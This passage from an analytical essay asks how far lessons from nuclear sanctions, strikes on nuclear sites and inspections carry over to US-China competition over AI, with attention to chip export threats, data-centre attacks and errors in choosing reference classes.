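Nobody has counted the governments that considered a frontier AI project and dropped it, so there is no base rate to adjust for states that have not begun. At most, the evidence can show the direction of a threat's effect, not its size. A credible threat to withhold chips would probably make a state that depends on them less likely to start a project, provided it could not get similar chips elsewhere. If China could supply them, the threat might only change where the state bought its hardware.

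*Elements of External Validity* separates predicting the size of an effect in a new setting from predicting its sign. Researchers in some fields can test how accurate either kind of prediction is. Collins, in *Generalisability*, describes Eva Vivalt's review of 635 papers on international development, with 15,024 estimates for 20 types of programme. Vivalt examined how well a programme's results predict even the sign of its effect elsewhere. There are 22 episodes of nuclear sanctions but no AI cases to check them against, so a precise forecast would hide how much of it was judgement.

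The sixth step is to identify what would change the answer. The strongest evidence on the main rivals would be an offer by one to lift its chip or mineral controls in return for a specific limit on AI, whether or not the other accepted. For dependent states, an early sign may come from the chip rule. Data-centre operators that already serve restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to get a licence. If they drop those customers, American chips still provide leverage over third countries, but if they switch to Chinese chips, that leverage is weaker than it looks. Neither response would show whether a government would give up a project of its own. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) also notes that officials will review applications case by case, so generous licensing could leave the threat untested.

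### Attacks, inspections and harder terms

Iran still bars inspectors from its bombed sites and demands a permanent end to the war before it will let them back. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the IAEA has lost track of low-enriched uranium at those sites as well as the more dangerous stock.

Other attacks did not end inspections. Inspectors kept visiting Osirak after the 1981 attack, while Iraq did nuclear work elsewhere. Iraq accepted much stricter inspections in 1991, but only after losing a war. A more defensible generalization is that a government that survives an attack undefeated has more reason to hide its work and rarely accepts stricter inspections in response.

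Step 2 compares the parts of the two cases. No agreement between the United States and China lets inspectors into AI data centres, so an attack could not end inspections. It could, however, cut off the information that rivals now get in other ways. Companies publish research and sometimes whole models, and since September 2026 the two governments have had a dialogue on AI risks. A government whose data centre had been attacked could recall its negotiators and order its companies to publish nothing.

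Without inspections, two AI powers would also have no agreed count of chips to start from. Before the strikes on Iran, the IAEA had calculated how much enriched uranium the country held, so any future negotiator knows what Iran has to account for. An attacker would have less to lose than in Iran, where there were inspections, but the parties would have more to do before they could verify a limit.

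The claim about harder terms transfers more easily, since it requires only that the two sides are talking or might talk.

Step 3 is to identify the differences that matter, the most important being that an AI rival could retaliate in kind. Iran had no realistic way to bomb enrichment plants in the United States, but it could reach American data centres in the Gulf. On 1 March 2026, the day after the first American and Israeli strikes, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that Amazon had built its Emirati network to survive the loss of one of its three zones. The attack knocked out two, and banks and payment companies lost services. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it handled work for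 the American military. Amazon declined to comment on that claim.

More than six months later, the damaged sites were still mostly offline, according to Hindustan Times. According to the same report, AI data centres are usually much larger than these cloud facilities, and so easier to hit, and each gigawatt of capacity costs at least $50 billion. If Iran could do this much damage with drones, the United States and China could presumably do more to each other.

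The strikes show that retaliation against data centres is feasible, but not that the fear of it deters anyone. The United States and Israel had already attacked Iran despite its ability to hit back at the Gulf. The data centres were also in third countries and belonged to a private company. An attack on one in Virginia or Inner Mongolia might lead to a much wider war.

Retaliation could help or hinder negotiations. Two governments that had each lost data centres might want a truce, and a truce that covered AI would need some way to check compliance. The export truce of October 2025 also followed retaliation by both sides, though the measures they used were easy to reverse. But Emirati officials responded to the drone strikes by considering underground data centres, which would cost far more, and the government let some organisations move their data abroad. If great powers responded to sabotage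 by burying and dispersing their computing, inspection would be harder even if both sides agreed to it.

The target's view of the attacker's motive could also determine the direction of the effect. *Against racing to AGI* argues that mutual threats will slow development without escalation only if both sides believe the danger of sabotage is real. It adds that this belief may depend mostly on thinking the rival sees advanced AI as extremely dangerous or as a route to decisive advantage. A government that saw an attack as an attempt to ruin a commercial competitor would have less reason to think inspections could prevent another.

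Step 4 is to identify the reference classes. The class most similar in the action taken is attacks on nuclear sites whose owners were not defeated: Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025. None of these states had nuclear weapons, and all would have had great difficulty striking the attacker's nuclear programme in return. The best match for the AI rivals would be attacks by one nuclear-armed power on another's most valued technology projects, but there is no clear case of this. Adding Iraq in 1991 would give the first class one success in four, but Iraq had been defeated, so that case is evidence about a different kind of state.

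Step 5 gives the direction of the effect, provided the attack is one-sided. After such an attack, the target would probably demand more before accepting a limit and would be slower to admit inspectors, but three or four cases are too few to show by how much. After an exchange of attacks, the direction is uncertain.

Whether an attack makes a verified limit more likely depends on the chance that retaliation frightens both sides into a truce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a limit is 20 per cent without an attack, 10 per cent after an attack with no truce, and 40 per cent after an attack that leads to a truce. If t is the chance of a truce after an attack, the overall chance of a limit after an attack is 0.1 + 0.3t, which reaches 20 per cent when t is one-third. A defender of sabotage would have to argue that a truce is more likely than that, and that the extra chance of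 a limit is worth the risk of escalation.

Step 6 is to identify what would change the answer. If a cyberattack damaged an AI project in one of the two countries, a record of what then happened to their dialogue would be much better evidence than another nuclear case. Even a small inspection system, if created before any attack, would also change the answer, because each side would then have something to lose and Iran's experience would be more relevant.

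### Five common errors

Analysts who count only visible cases usually quote a success rate without mentioning governments that gave way early or never started. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser argue that both camps in the debate over nuclear coercion neglect this kind of selection. Success rates can also mislead because demands differ in size. In a hypothetical example on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, strong states demand 90 per cent of what is in dispute, weak states demand 30 per cent, and each group gets its way half the time. Both groups have the same success rate, but the strong states gain three times as much.

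Choosing the reference class after reaching the conclusion is harder to catch, because any single class can look sensible. Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, gives a success rate of 16 per cent for nuclear-armed states that threatened states without nuclear weapons, and 33 per cent for challengers that had no nuclear weapons. A sceptic about coercion could quote the lower figure and an enthusiast the higher one, though neither class includes a dispute between two nuclear powers. It helps to ask why the class was drawn where it was, and whether the conclusion would still hold if a case or two were added or removed.

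Counting one case twice often looks like independent confirmation. Libya can appear in one list as a success for sanctions and in another as a success for the threat of force, so a reader who adds the lists together counts one decision as two successes. The 7 per cent in the sanctions table came from a less obvious version of this mistake, in which an analyst adjusts a rate for a feature that most of the cases used to calculate it already share.

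Some people reject the nuclear comparison over any difference, such as AI's software, speed or private developers, without saying how that difference would change a government's response to a threat. Collins's *Validity* argues that asking only whether a result holds elsewhere, yes or no, both overstates and understates the result's worth. The Iranian result cannot carry over unchanged, since there are no AI inspections for an attack to end, but it is still useful because it draws attention to the informal openness that an attack could end instead.

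The opposite carelessness is to ignore differences that cancel out. It tends to show when every difference listed in an argument favours the author's side. In the first transfer, low dependence halved the odds from a starting rate of 30 per cent and a narrow, mutual demand doubled them, so together they would leave the rate at 30 per cent. Someone who mentioned only dependence would report 18 per cent, and someone who mentioned only the demand would report 46 per cent. Differences seldom cancel exactly, though. If the narrow demand tripled the odds, the rate would be 39 per cent.
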